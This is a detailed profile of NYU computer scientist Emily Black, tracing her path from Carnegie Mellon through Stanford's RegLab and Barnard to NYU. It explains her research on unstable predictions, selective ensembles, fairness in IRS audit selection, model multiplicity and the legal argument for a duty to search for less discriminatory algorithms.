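# Emily Black: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Barnard College and New York University

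## Career, collaborators and research agenda

Emily Black is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies how automated decision systems can harm the people they evaluate. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and the US tax authority to choose whom to audit. On her website, Black describes her work as finding ways to tell whether an AI system will harm the public, and connecting that research to law and policy so that governments can regulate such systems better. In nearly all of her work, she tries to identify which human choice led a system to treat someone unfairly or arbitrarily, and whether its makers could have chosen better.

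Black's field is usually called algorithmic fairness. It grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, after reporters and researchers found racial bias in software that predicts reoffending and gender bias in software for hiring. A common approach is to compare a finished system's decisions for different groups, such as men and women, and adjust the system until it meets a chosen measure of equality. Black thinks this approach starts too late, and much of her research examines how people build the systems.

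### How a bank builds a lending model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It collects training data, which here means records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and loan outcomes. A learning program searches these records for patterns and produces a model, a formula (often a very large one) that turns a new applicant's details into a prediction. To measure the model's accuracy, the bank tests it on past borrowers whose records it kept out of the training data. If the model is right about 900 of 1,000 borrowers, its accuracy is 90%.

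Training usually involves some chance, since many kinds of model start from random values and the program may also shuffle the records. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. A different seed gives the bank a slightly different model, perhaps just as accurate. With the new model, the bank may refuse someone it would have approved with the old one, though nobody there would think of choosing the seed as a lending decision.

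The seed is one choice among many. Before training, someone decides whether a borrower who was late once counts as having repaid, which years of loans to use, and which facts about applicants to include. Afterwards, someone picks one model from several candidates, sets the score above which the bank lends, and tells loan officers what to do with the scores. Together, these choices make up the modelling pipeline. Any of them can disadvantage a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. For instance, if the bank treats one late payment as a failure to repay, it may turn away more people from a group whose members often have irregular wages, though no one at the bank intends this.

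Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) complained in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that practitioners often reduce fairness to enforcing one arbitrarily chosen measure. In *Pipeline-aware Approaches to Algorithmic Harms*, Black (2024) proposed to an NYU audience that they instead examine every step of the machine-learning pipeline. This can expose problems that a comparison of outcomes would miss. For example, whether a person gets a loan could depend on whether an unrelated person was in the training data. Examining each step can also reveal remedies that reduce predictive performance less.

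### From Wesleyan to NYU

Black earned a BA in mathematics and computer science from Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 2017. New York University's engineering school, Tandon, also lists English among her majors. In July 2018 she began a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Matt Fredrikson, finishing in May 2022.

Two summer positions during Black's doctorate shaped much of her later work. From June to August 2020 she was a research fellow at RegLab, a group at Stanford Law School that helps government agencies use data and machine learning. In an earlier CV, she described the job as work with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, on biases in its audit systems, "largely on the axis of income". The following summer she was an intern at Microsoft Research under Solon Barocas, where she developed a framework for what model multiplicity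 means for US discrimination law. Model multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that differ in their individual predictions.

Both projects went into her thesis, a 188-page report that Carnegie Mellon issued in July 2022. Its central claim is that choices throughout the pipeline affect how fair a model is. Black begins with instability. She argues that if a small change in how a model learns can reverse a decision about someone's life, the decision rests on an arbitrary modelling choice, which is a form of unfairness regardless of group averages. She then uses the tax audits as a case study in making a system fairer, and reports that changes seemingly unrelated to fairness can do this, often with less loss of predictive performance than people expect from such corrections. This is probably the thesis's most useful claim for developers, though the evidence comes from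 a single agency. The last part covers the benefits, dangers and legal consequences of model multiplicity. A developer who can choose among many equally good models can look for a fairer one, but can also misuse that freedom.

*(Un)Fairness Along the AI Pipeline* (Black, 2022) lists Fredrikson as chair of the thesis committee and Alexandra Chouldechova, Rayid Ghani, Hoda Heidari and Barocas as its other members. All five have also written papers with Black. The university's School of Computer Science gave the thesis an honourable mention for its dissertation award.

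In August 2022 Black returned to RegLab as a postdoctoral fellow under its director, Daniel Ho. In summer 2023 she became an assistant professor of computer science at Barnard College, the women's college affiliated with Columbia University. She joined NYU in August 2024 in a joint post, as assistant professor of computer science and engineering at Tandon and of data science at the Center for Data Science. NYU's *PhD Advisors* page lists her as tenure-track faculty. She was still an assistant professor when she spoke at NYU's *Global AI Frontier Lab Seminar Series with Dr. Emily Black* (2026) on 31 August.

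### Collaborators and venues

Black did very little of this work alone, and the list of co-authors explains much of the research's move from computer science towards law. Fredrikson, whose background is in the security and privacy of software and machine learning, co-authored the five technical conference papers that came out of Black's doctorate between 2019 and 2022 and had no legal or government partner. They include the work on unstable predictions and on selective ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on each case and give no answer when the vote is too close.

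Ho is a law professor, and his lab's dealings with agencies let Black study a government system together with the people who run it, an opportunity few academics in the field have. The IRS research came from the lab, as did a 2021 *Denver Law Review* article that Black wrote with Ho, Maneesh Agrawala and Fei-Fei Li on how to test facial recognition systems before using them in a new setting.

Barocas has worked with Black on both technical and legal research. He studies the ethics and policy of machine learning, co-wrote a textbook on fairness, and co-founded the conference where Black has published most often. After the Microsoft internship, Black and Barocas wrote a paper on model multiplicity with Manish Raghavan. The two then wrote a long legal article, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, with Koepke and two others. It argues that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to search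 for models that do the same job with a smaller gap between groups.

The team for that article needed people who knew the law and how policymakers apply it. Pauline Kim teaches employment discrimination law at Washington University in St. Louis, and before becoming an academic she represented low-income workers in discrimination cases in San Francisco. Logan Koepke is a project director at Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, and helps lead its federal advocacy on algorithms. His colleague Mingwei Hsu is a former data scientist at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. These details come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024), a digest of prize-winning papers.

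Talia Gillis, a Columbia law professor who specialises in consumer finance, has been Black's most frequent legal co-author since then. Gillis, Black and Zara Hall wrote the 2024 paper on D-hacking, their term for choosing or testing models so that they look non-discriminatory when checked but still discriminate in use. Gillis also worked on a 2025 paper about discrimination tests for generative AI and a working paper about applying consumer-protection law to algorithms.

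Since 2025, Black's collaborators have included Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and Jenny Yang, a former commissioner. The EEOC enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Burrows and Yang wrote a working paper with Black and Kim, arguing that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, supports efforts to reduce bias in hiring systems. The argument is timely because the Trump administration has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few tools available until Congress passes new legislation.

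Where the papers appear says something about whom they are for. In computer science, conferences rather than journals publish much of the important work, and reviewers judge full papers. The most recent CV from Black lists fifteen selected conference papers:

| Venue | Papers | What kind of venue it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) | 7 | Interdisciplinary: computer science, law, social science, humanities |
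| ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | 4 | A leading machine-learning conference, mainly technical |
| EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization) | 2 | Computing and economics applied to access and inequality |
| Others | 2 | One on natural-language processing, one on secure and trustworthy machine learning |

FAccT is the natural place to present work like this. The UT Austin School of Information (2026) calls it the leading interdisciplinary venue on the social impacts of algorithmic systems. Law reviews are journals attached to law schools. Students edit most of them, and an article may run to many dozens of pages. Lawyers, judges and regulators are more likely to read a law review article than a conference paper, but student editors are not specialist referees, so a law review article and an ICLR paper are checked quite differently.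 A version of the article on less discriminatory algorithms was presented at FAccT in 2024 as "non-archival", meaning that the conference did not publish the text, and the full article appeared in the *Georgetown Law Journal*.

### The IDEA Lab and what it means by "AI safety"

Black leads the IDEA Lab (Impact-Driven Evaluation of AI) at NYU. The lab's website lists three PhD students, Falaah Arif Khan, Eliza Berman and Sajel Surati, along with several master's students and undergraduates.

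The IDEA Lab calls its first research area "algorithmic fairness and AI safety". It covers tests that identify harms, tools that help explain why they arise, and methods for training or selecting accurate models that do less harm. The lab uses "safety" to mean protecting the public from harm in ordinary high-stakes matters, above all fair access to jobs, credit, housing and health. The area also includes work on arbitrary decisions and on the quality and variety of text produced by large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

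Many people use "AI safety" to mean keeping very capable systems from deceiving their operators, helping with weapons or escaping human control. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe tensions between AI safety and AI ethics, and group the ways of dealing with them into four types, from "radical confrontation" to "critical bridging". The lab uses both terms in one heading, but judging by its list of topics, most of its research would count as AI ethics under the older division.

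The lab's second area is law and governance, which covers what existing law requires of companies that use AI in high-stakes settings, how they can comply, and which policies have worked in practice. When Black arrived, she said in NYU Tandon's *New faculty* (2024) that "there are ways to game the requirements that exist", and that new interpretations could strengthen current law. The D-hacking paper examines such gaming, and the Georgetown article offers one such interpretation. She also called President Biden's executive order on AI a good start. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and both of her working papers from that year rely on much older law.

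The remaining area is the study of AI systems already in use. The lab lists two projects here, one on fairness in the US tax system and one on recruiters. For the second, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people who use generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026).

### Teaching, awards and policy work

Black's teaching has been closely related to her research. As a doctoral student, she assisted with a 200-student machine-learning course and gave guest classes on ethics in departments such as robotics. At Barnard, she taught a seminar on technology and society. Her NYU courses include Responsible Data Science and Accountable (Gen)AI: Harms, Law, and Practice.

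Black held an Amazon Graduate Research Fellowship in 2021. In February 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, chose the article on less discriminatory algorithms as one of nine winners of its Privacy Papers for Policymakers prize, which goes to research that the judges think legislators and agencies can use. Wang reports in *AI Audits, Equity Awareness in Data Privacy Methods, and Facial Recognition Technologies* that Black discussed the paper with Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance at the ceremony on Capitol Hill. She argued there that businesses should have to look for less discriminatory alternatives without waiting for a complaint. This would be a change, according to Barnard College (2024), because the burden of finding such an alternative has fallen on the outsiders who bring a case, and they rarely have the data or the expertise.

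She began her policy work on a smaller scale, as a consultant to the Policing Project at NYU from January to May 2021. She helped organise meetings on regulating facial recognition, worked on fact sheets and explained the technology to the project's lawyers.

On 10 July 2026 Black and Yang spoke on a panel at NYU School of Law for people who run diversity programmes. Black told them that a hiring tool may be unbiased in one setting and biased in another, so a vendor's assurances are not enough. According to HR Brew's *AI governance should be part of the DEI playbook* (2026), she urged them to test any tool on their own organisation's data, in the setting where they meant to use it. She advised them to decide first what they wanted from the tool, and then ask their IT department for a way to measure whether it was doing that.

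## Doctoral and Stanford research: unstable predictions and tax audits

Black's early papers with Fredrikson test whether changing something that should not matter, at first a person's group, changes the decision. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) matched each person in one group with a similar counterpart in another, keeping the total difference across all the matches as small as possible, and listed everyone whose counterpart got a different result. They tried this on Chicago police data, using a model they had deliberately biased towards drug arrests. Of the 3,683 Black people in the high-risk category, 1,290 had a white counterpart in the low-risk one, and the test correctly identified drug arrests as the likely reason.

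### One stranger in the training data

By 2021, Black and Fredrikson had stopped comparing groups. Their paper *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) considers a loan decision that depends on whether an unrelated person was in the training data. The case does not involve race or sex, and the bank need not have treated similar applicants any better. They still call the decision unfair, because the bank could not justify it with consistent criteria.

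They call this leave-one-out unfairness, and define it for a training method h, a training set S and a person x:

LUF(h, S, x) = max |Pr[h(S) predicts k for x] − Pr[h(S without i) predicts k for x]|

The maximum is taken over every person i in the training set and every possible prediction k, so the score is the largest change in the chance that x gets a particular prediction when one person is removed and the model is retrained. With a fixed random seed, training on the same data always gives the same model, so the score is 1 if removing some person changes x's prediction and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that wrongly refuses x every time scores 0.

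These flips may just be borderline cases, since any cut-off has people close to it and a tiny change will push some of them across. An experiment can test this by checking who gets flipped.

Black and Fredrikson trained neural networks on five public datasets. They removed one record, retrained with the same seed, and repeated this for 100 different records (50 for a dataset of faces). Then they measured the share of predictions that changed at least once. It was about 7% on German Credit, a set of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks, and about 10% on Adult, which uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other datasets contained brain recordings, photos of clothing, and pairs of faces for the model to match. Across all five, the share ranged from about 4% to about 77%, and was highest for the faces.

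The face pairs used in training also varied from run to run, which may have affected the 77% figure. With the pairs held fixed, the share was still about 69%, according to the appendix of *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, but accuracy was only 76%, compared with 87% in the main experiment.

These shares also combine the effects of many removals, and a single removal changed fewer predictions. For example, removing a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry from Adult changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree who had no obvious connection to him. The original model had predicted with 87% confidence that she earned more than $50,000. The experiment tried only 100 removals from the Adult training set, which has almost 15,000 records, so the share of people whom some removal would affect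 is probably higher than 10%.

The woman's case also shows why the borderline reply fails for neural networks. On most of the datasets, a substantial portion of the unstable predictions had confidence above 90%. The reply works much better for linear models, which add up weighted facts about a person. Their predictions flipped for far fewer people on every dataset except the faces, and nearly all the flips were close calls. On German Credit and Adult, the linear models were also within half a percentage point of the neural networks' accuracy. A lender with data like this would lose almost no accuracy by using the simpler model, which seems to me the most practical result in the paper. It does not carry over to every task. On the brain recordings, the linear model was right 81% of the time and the neural network 97%.

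Black and Fredrikson also tested whether two techniques that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs would help with changes in the training data. Adversarial training, which trains the model on examples altered to fool it, roughly doubled the share of unstable predictions in most cases, and raised it from about 10% to about 25% on the Adult dataset. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to a person's details many times and averages the results, changed the share by less than one percentage point on most datasets. Black and Fredrikson call these effects opposite in their abstract, which is too strong because the effect of smoothing was negligible.

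Differential privacy is more promising in theory. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, and two numbers, ε and δ, set how strict the limit is. Black and Fredrikson prove that it keeps leave-one-out unfairness to at most e^ε − 1 + δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, removing one record can change a person's chance of a given prediction by at most about 10.5 percentage points. But the limit loosens quickly as ε grows, and above about 0.69 it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

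### Letting several models vote

Changing the random seed caused about as much instability as removing a person. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed selective ensembles as a remedy for both. The models' vote counts only when it is too lopsided to put down to luck, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Train n models in the same way, each from a different seed.
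2. Collect their predictions for a new applicant and count the votes.
3. Take the two answers with the most votes and run a two-sided binomial test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if every vote were a fair coin toss between the two answers.
4. If the p-value is no higher than a threshold α, fixed in advance, give the leading answer. Otherwise, abstain.

A selective ensemble is meant to find the true majority prediction, the answer that would come up most often if the developer could keep training models forever. Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove that for any applicant, the probability that the ensemble gives a different answer is at most α.

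With α set at 0.05 and ten models, a 9–1 vote has a p-value of 22/1,024, or about 0.021, so the ensemble answers. An 8–2 vote has a p-value of 112/1,024, or about 0.109, so the ensemble abstains. With five models, even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so the ensemble always abstains, and it needs at least six models to answer at all. Larger ensembles can accept narrower majorities, such as 12–3 with fifteen models or 15–5 with twenty.

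The team tested this on seven datasets, with α at 0.05. For comparison, they drew 24 single models at random and counted the test cases on which at least two disagreed. Four of the datasets give a good idea of the results for models trained from different seeds:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Cases where single models disagreed | Abstentions, ten models | Abstentions, twenty models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
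| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | Default on credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Warfarin | Dose of a blood thinner | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |

Predictions on German Credit look far less stable here than in the earlier paper by Black and Fredrikson. Even when the models differed by one training record instead of by random seed, single models disagreed on 26% of cases, compared with about 7% in the earlier paper. The level of instability evidently depends a lot on the set-up, so I would not generalize any of these figures to credit scoring as a whole.

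No two selective ensembles gave contradictory answers on any test case. This is a strong result for ensembles of ten or more, but ensembles of five avoided contradictions only because they abstained on everyone. One ensemble could still answer for an applicant on whom another abstained.

Someone still has to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains, which on German Credit are almost three applicants in ten. The published averages imply that the ten-model ensembles were right about 81% of the time when they answered, while a plain majority vote would have been right on only about 58% of the remaining cases. If a bank sends these applicants to loan officers, the result may still depend on chance, because it could vary with the officer assigned. If the bank treats an abstention as a refusal, it turns applicants down because the model's predictions for them are unstable. The team leaves this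 decision to whoever uses the method.

A consistent prediction can still be wrong. If a bank's records make some group look riskier than it is, ten models trained on those records will probably all learn the same mistake and pass the test with a vote of 10–0. A bank that used selective ensembles to deal with arbitrariness would still have to check for bias separately.

Even models that agree on an answer may reach it in different ways. On German Credit, pairs of similarly accurate models shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. This is a problem for a lender that has to explain a refusal. A common form of explanation is a counterfactual, a changed version of the application that the model would have accepted. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson, Zifan Wang and Anupam Datta found that counterfactuals could fail up to 94%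 of the time on a nearly identical model, so an applicant could make the suggested changes and be refused again after a routine retraining. Asking for bigger changes did not reliably solve the problem, so the team designed a search for changes that place the application where the model is confident and its output varies slowly.

### Whom to audit

The tax study grew out of RegLab's work with the IRS and concerns the choice of what a model should predict, which is much more deliberate than the choice of a random seed. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) examined how different models would spread audits across income groups. Black and Hadi Elzayn contributed equally, and Alexandra Chouldechova, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Ho supervised.

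Most fairness research concerns treating similar people alike. Vertical equity is the principle that people in relevantly different positions should receive appropriately different treatment, which is familiar in tax policy, where richer people usually pay higher rates. The team had reason to think that audits were failing this standard. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1 million, even though the highest earners were the most likely to understate their tax and understated it by the most on average.

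To measure this properly, the team needed audits of people whom the IRS had no reason to suspect. It had about 71,900 from a research programme in which the IRS audited a random sample of taxpayers line by line between 2010 and 2014. It also had records of about 792,000 ordinary audits from 2014, which showed whom the IRS normally chose to audit.

The team trained several models on the random audits, used each one to rank taxpayers, and selected the top 0.644%, about 1.1 million returns a year, which matched the average audit rate for the period. The IRS keeps its own models confidential, so the team used linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method, to approximate the agency's past approach. It compared this with random forests and gradient boosting, two more flexible methods that combine many decision trees. At first, every model predicted whether a taxpayer had understated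 their tax by more than $200. Later, the team had the flexible models predict the amount instead.

| Model | What it predicted | Revenue per year | Audits that found no significant underpayment | Cost to the IRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes or no | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Yes or no | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Yes or no | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn |
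| Random forest | Amount | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn |

When predicting only whether someone had underpaid, the flexible models were clearly better at finding people who had, but they raised less money and shifted audits toward people with lower incomes. The simple model's audit rate rose roughly with income, while the random forest concentrated audits on lower-middle and middle incomes and selected no one from the top fifth of earners.

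This happens because a yes-or-no model ranks taxpayers by how likely they are to owe more tax, regardless of the amount. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. The yes-or-no model ranks the first one higher. A model that predicts the amount ranks the second one higher, because the expected amount is $8,000 rather than $450. Richer people's errors tend to be larger but harder to predict, so the yes-or-no model directs audits away from them, even though no one designed it to do so.

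When the team switched to predicting amounts, audit rates rose almost steadily with income and came close to the rates that perfect knowledge of everyone's errors would have produced. Revenue from the random forest more than tripled. The gain over the simple model was about 68%, which is probably the fairer comparison because the simple model is closest to the IRS's historical practice.

The change also raised the share of audits that found nothing significant, from 3.5% to 23.3% for the random forest. At 1.1 million audits a year, roughly 260,000 people would be audited needlessly, compared with about 39,000 under the yes-or-no version. They would mostly be better off than the people they replaced, and perhaps better able to cope, but the study has no data on how much an audit burdens the taxpayer.

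Standard fairness corrections did much worse. The team retrained the yes-or-no random forest under a constraint called equalised odds, which requires equal audit rates across income groups among people who had underpaid, and also among those who had not. Revenue fell from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, and the model still audited the highest earners too little. A direct rule that audit rates must never fall as income rises cost only about $50 million, but it mostly produced a flat rate from the fourth income tenth upwards. Changing what the model predicted worked better than adding fairness constraints, and this is the main evidence for Black's claim in the thesis that a fairer system need not perform worse.

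But the result depends on the budget. Predicting amounts led to audits that cost about $500 million a year, while the team estimated that the IRS had been spending about $125 million. When the team capped spending at that level and worked down each model's ranking until the money ran out, the random forest that predicted amounts raised $2.2 billion and the yes-or-no version raised $3.7 billion. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so the budget covered few of them.

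Choosing cases by their return per dollar brought in far more, about $21 billion, but nearly all the audits then fell on people with low incomes. That figure may include tax that people did not owe, because the IRS audits many low earners by post and counts a failure to reply as an admission. In one study the team cites, up to 75% of postal audits of a tax credit for low-paid workers ended in a finding of non-compliance because the letter never arrived, the taxpayer did not answer, or the taxpayer sent too little evidence. Low-income audits look like good value partly because the IRS has decided to run them this way.

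These findings are based on tax returns from 2010 to 2014 and the team's approximation of a confidential system, so they cannot show how the IRS selects audits today. Earlier research found that the random audits also miss some evasion by high earners, so the study probably understates the case for auditing them.

### A research agenda for the whole pipeline

A well-known case in health care also shows that the choice of target matters. Black and colleagues discussed it alongside the tax study in their 2023 paper on pipeline-aware fairness. An algorithm used patients' past costs to judge how sick they were, which added to racial disparities in who received extra care because the relation between cost and sickness differed for Black and white patients.

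Tracing an unfair result back to the choice that caused it is hard, as the team found when it tried to teach the approach. One of its members gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how each step of the pipeline can cause harm. The students then had half an hour to diagnose a system in a field of their choice, and many struggled. One group said a child-welfare tool harmed Black families because it recorded only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused the harm. Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data, without saying which data or how.

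Professionals have trouble too. When outside investigators looked for a less discriminatory version of a lending model at the consumer finance firm Upstart, they tried different combinations of input features and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. They found a candidate, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model.

The team then looked for tools that might help. It collected about 1,000 papers, most of them published between 2018 and 2022, and judged that about 300 dealt with a specific step of the pipeline. Most of these concerned the training of the model itself. There was very little on whether to build a system in the first place, and the survey turned up no technique for correcting biases that enter when people work alongside a model. The team asked researchers to:

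- document the choices that developers make in real projects
- connect the people who discover problems with the people who design fixes
- study how choices at different steps interact
- fill the gaps in neglected steps, especially in ways of measuring harm
- give developers guidance for when every available option is biased in some way

The paper also introduces Pipeline Cards, a form on which developers record and question their choices at each step. The team was still testing this first version with students and practitioners. The survey gives some reason for caution about the cards, because the team found no study showing that datasheets, a similar and much better-known form for describing datasets, prevent mistakes when people build real models.

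Checking any of these choices for racial bias also requires data on race, which many organisations do not have. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023), Black and her co-authors show how to use estimated probabilities of each person's group membership to calculate upper and lower limits on the true gap between two groups, provided that certain statistical conditions hold.

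## Model multiplicity and the legal case for less discriminatory algorithms

The instability that Black studied as a doctoral student can also be useful. After the Microsoft Research internship, Black, Raghavan and Barocas explored this in *Model Multiplicity*, which they presented at FAccT in 2022.

They saw both opportunities and dangers in having many equally accurate models to choose from. Developers can pursue fairness or simplicity without giving up accuracy. But a developer who looks only at accuracy may unknowingly choose a needlessly unfair model, and one who wants to discriminate could choose it deliberately and use its accuracy as an excuse. Refused applicants also have a reasonable complaint if an equally accurate model would have approved them. Selective ensembles try to solve this last problem.

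### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 46 would. It has trained two models:

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Accuracy | Ratio of approval rates (B to A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 60 | 36 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 58 | 46 | 80% | 0.79 |

Each model makes 20 mistakes per group. The models differ mainly in their mistakes about group B. Model 1 wrongly refuses 15 members of group B and wrongly approves 5, while model 2 wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 10.

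The bank might still object to model 2. Across both groups, it approves 19 people who will not repay, compared with 15 for model 1, and a bad loan usually costs a bank more than a good one earns. Model 2 also approves four more people who will repay, but the profit on their loans may not cover the losses on the four extra bad ones. The bank's measure of performance therefore determines whether the two models are equally good, and much of the legal argument depends on this.

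### How a disparate impact case works

US law prohibits unjustified disparate impact in employment, housing and credit. A case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice, such as the use of model 1, puts a protected group at a disadvantage.
2. The company shows that it has a legitimate business need for the practice.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparate impact.

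Model 2 might be such an alternative, but the plaintiff has to find it first.

Courts have not always put that burden on the plaintiff. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Soon afterwards, a federal appeals court held that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The Supreme Court described the third step in 1975, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The statute defined alternative practices by the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before a ruling that Congress wanted to undo, but the law on that day was unclear.

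In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) use this history to argue that alternatives still matter to the company's own burden in step 2. A 2006 appeals court decision supports this argument. But both the 1991 law and the federal housing department's 2013 rule give the plaintiff the burden of showing an alternative, so courts would have to change their usual practice to accept it.

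### The argument for a duty to search

The paper is a short version of the *Georgetown Law Journal* article, and its argument has three premises:

- When a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less of it almost always exists.
- Developers can find one at reasonable cost, because they already build and compare many models in search of accuracy.
- Plaintiffs usually cannot, because they lack the money, the expertise and access to the company's data.

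Black and colleagues conclude that the duty to search should fall on developers. In step 2, a company would have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model. The plaintiff could still propose an alternative that the company missed.

A company would need a way to collect or estimate applicants' race and sex, and would have to measure disparities before and during the model's use. It would also need procedures for looking for alternatives, recording why it stopped looking, and deciding when to adopt one. The worse the disparity, the more the company should spend. The team also wants courts to make companies justify their measure of performance, so that a bank cannot choose a measure that rules out every fairer model. This only partly answers the objection to model 2. If bad loans do cost the bank more, it can justify counting them more heavily, and fewer models will qualify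 as equally good.

Equal accuracy is a deliberately strict test. Regulators have sometimes expected companies to accept a cost to reduce discrimination. For instance, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, it named alternative policies that would have reduced the lenders' interest income.

### Do fairer models exist?

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), two of whom have collaborated with Black, worked out when an equally good model with no disparity must exist. In the bank example, a perfect model would approve 60 people from group A and 46 from group B. Equalising the approval rates would take at least 14 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so a model with equal rates can be at most 93% accurate. For any model less accurate than that, a model with equal rates and at least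 the same accuracy is mathematically possible. Real models rarely come close to such limits, so the first premise looks sound.

But "mathematically possible" covers every way of sorting applicants into yes and no, including many that no training method would produce. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar, Black and colleagues (2025) used the same broad definition to measure how much accuracy a fairer model would lose. They studied the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible.

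Their method starts with an estimate, p, of each person's chance of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The most accurate model approves everyone for whom p is above 0.5. Reversing one decision lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, where N is the number of people. Reversing the decision for someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.1 expected mistakes, compared with 0.9 for someone with a 95% chance. To close a gap in approval rates between two groups with the least loss of accuracy, the method reverses decisions about people whose p is close to 0.5, refusing some from the group with the higher rate and approving some from the other.

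On German Credit and a health dataset with 184,308 records, this removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the Rashomon set, which represent the choices of a developer who considers only accuracy, were much less fair than the fairest ones available.

Closing the gap on the German Credit dataset reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, which Dai and colleagues treat as a warning sign that women are more exposed to arbitrary predictions. But the method closes the gap by turning women's refusals into approvals, so the higher rate for women seems an odd objection to it.

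Scarce resources are a harder test, because approving one person means refusing another. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients for a care programme. They generated models in four ways, kept the ones that performed almost as well as the best, and selected the patients with the highest scores. Even in the fairest of these selections, the Black patients had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. A different selection with just as many qualified patients would have lowered the ratio to about 0.9.

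However, the hospital could not have chosen that selection, because the researchers constructed it from the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody would know in advance. Their result is better evidence that good models tend to make similar selections. Any two of these selections treated about 95% of patients the same way, compared with about 75% across all the equally useful selections. A duty to search may therefore achieve little when every good model has learned the same bias. The LDA article partly allows for this, since it promises only a less discriminatory model, not a large improvement.

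### Can developers find them?

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also prove that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to that model as they liked. If an alternative has to be significantly better to count, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak reason not to search.

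They then tried a simple search. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by resampling the training data or changing the random seed, drew up to 100 of them, and picked the one with the smallest gap. On Adult, this reduced the gap on new data for every type of model, by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point or less for random forests. The random forests also performed slightly better, but logistic regression performed worse. On German Credit, which has few records and already had little disparity, the search made no significant difference.

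This search used people's group membership only to compare finished models, whereas Dai and colleagues' method for closing the gaps reverses individual decisions according to group. That difference could matter a great deal in court. Black and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions does not rule out LDA searches. They say the ruling concerned the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not directly apply to private companies, and that a developer who compares the racial effects of several models is not deciding anyone's application by race.

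The reply works for the simple search, but not for reversing decisions by group. Even according to the article, training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The most impressive figures therefore come from the technique that is hardest to defend. The safer approach gave mixed results in the Rashomon-set study. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two percentage points, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have 46% less disparity than the most accurate one. On the health data, random sampling achieved little unless the team limited it to linear models.

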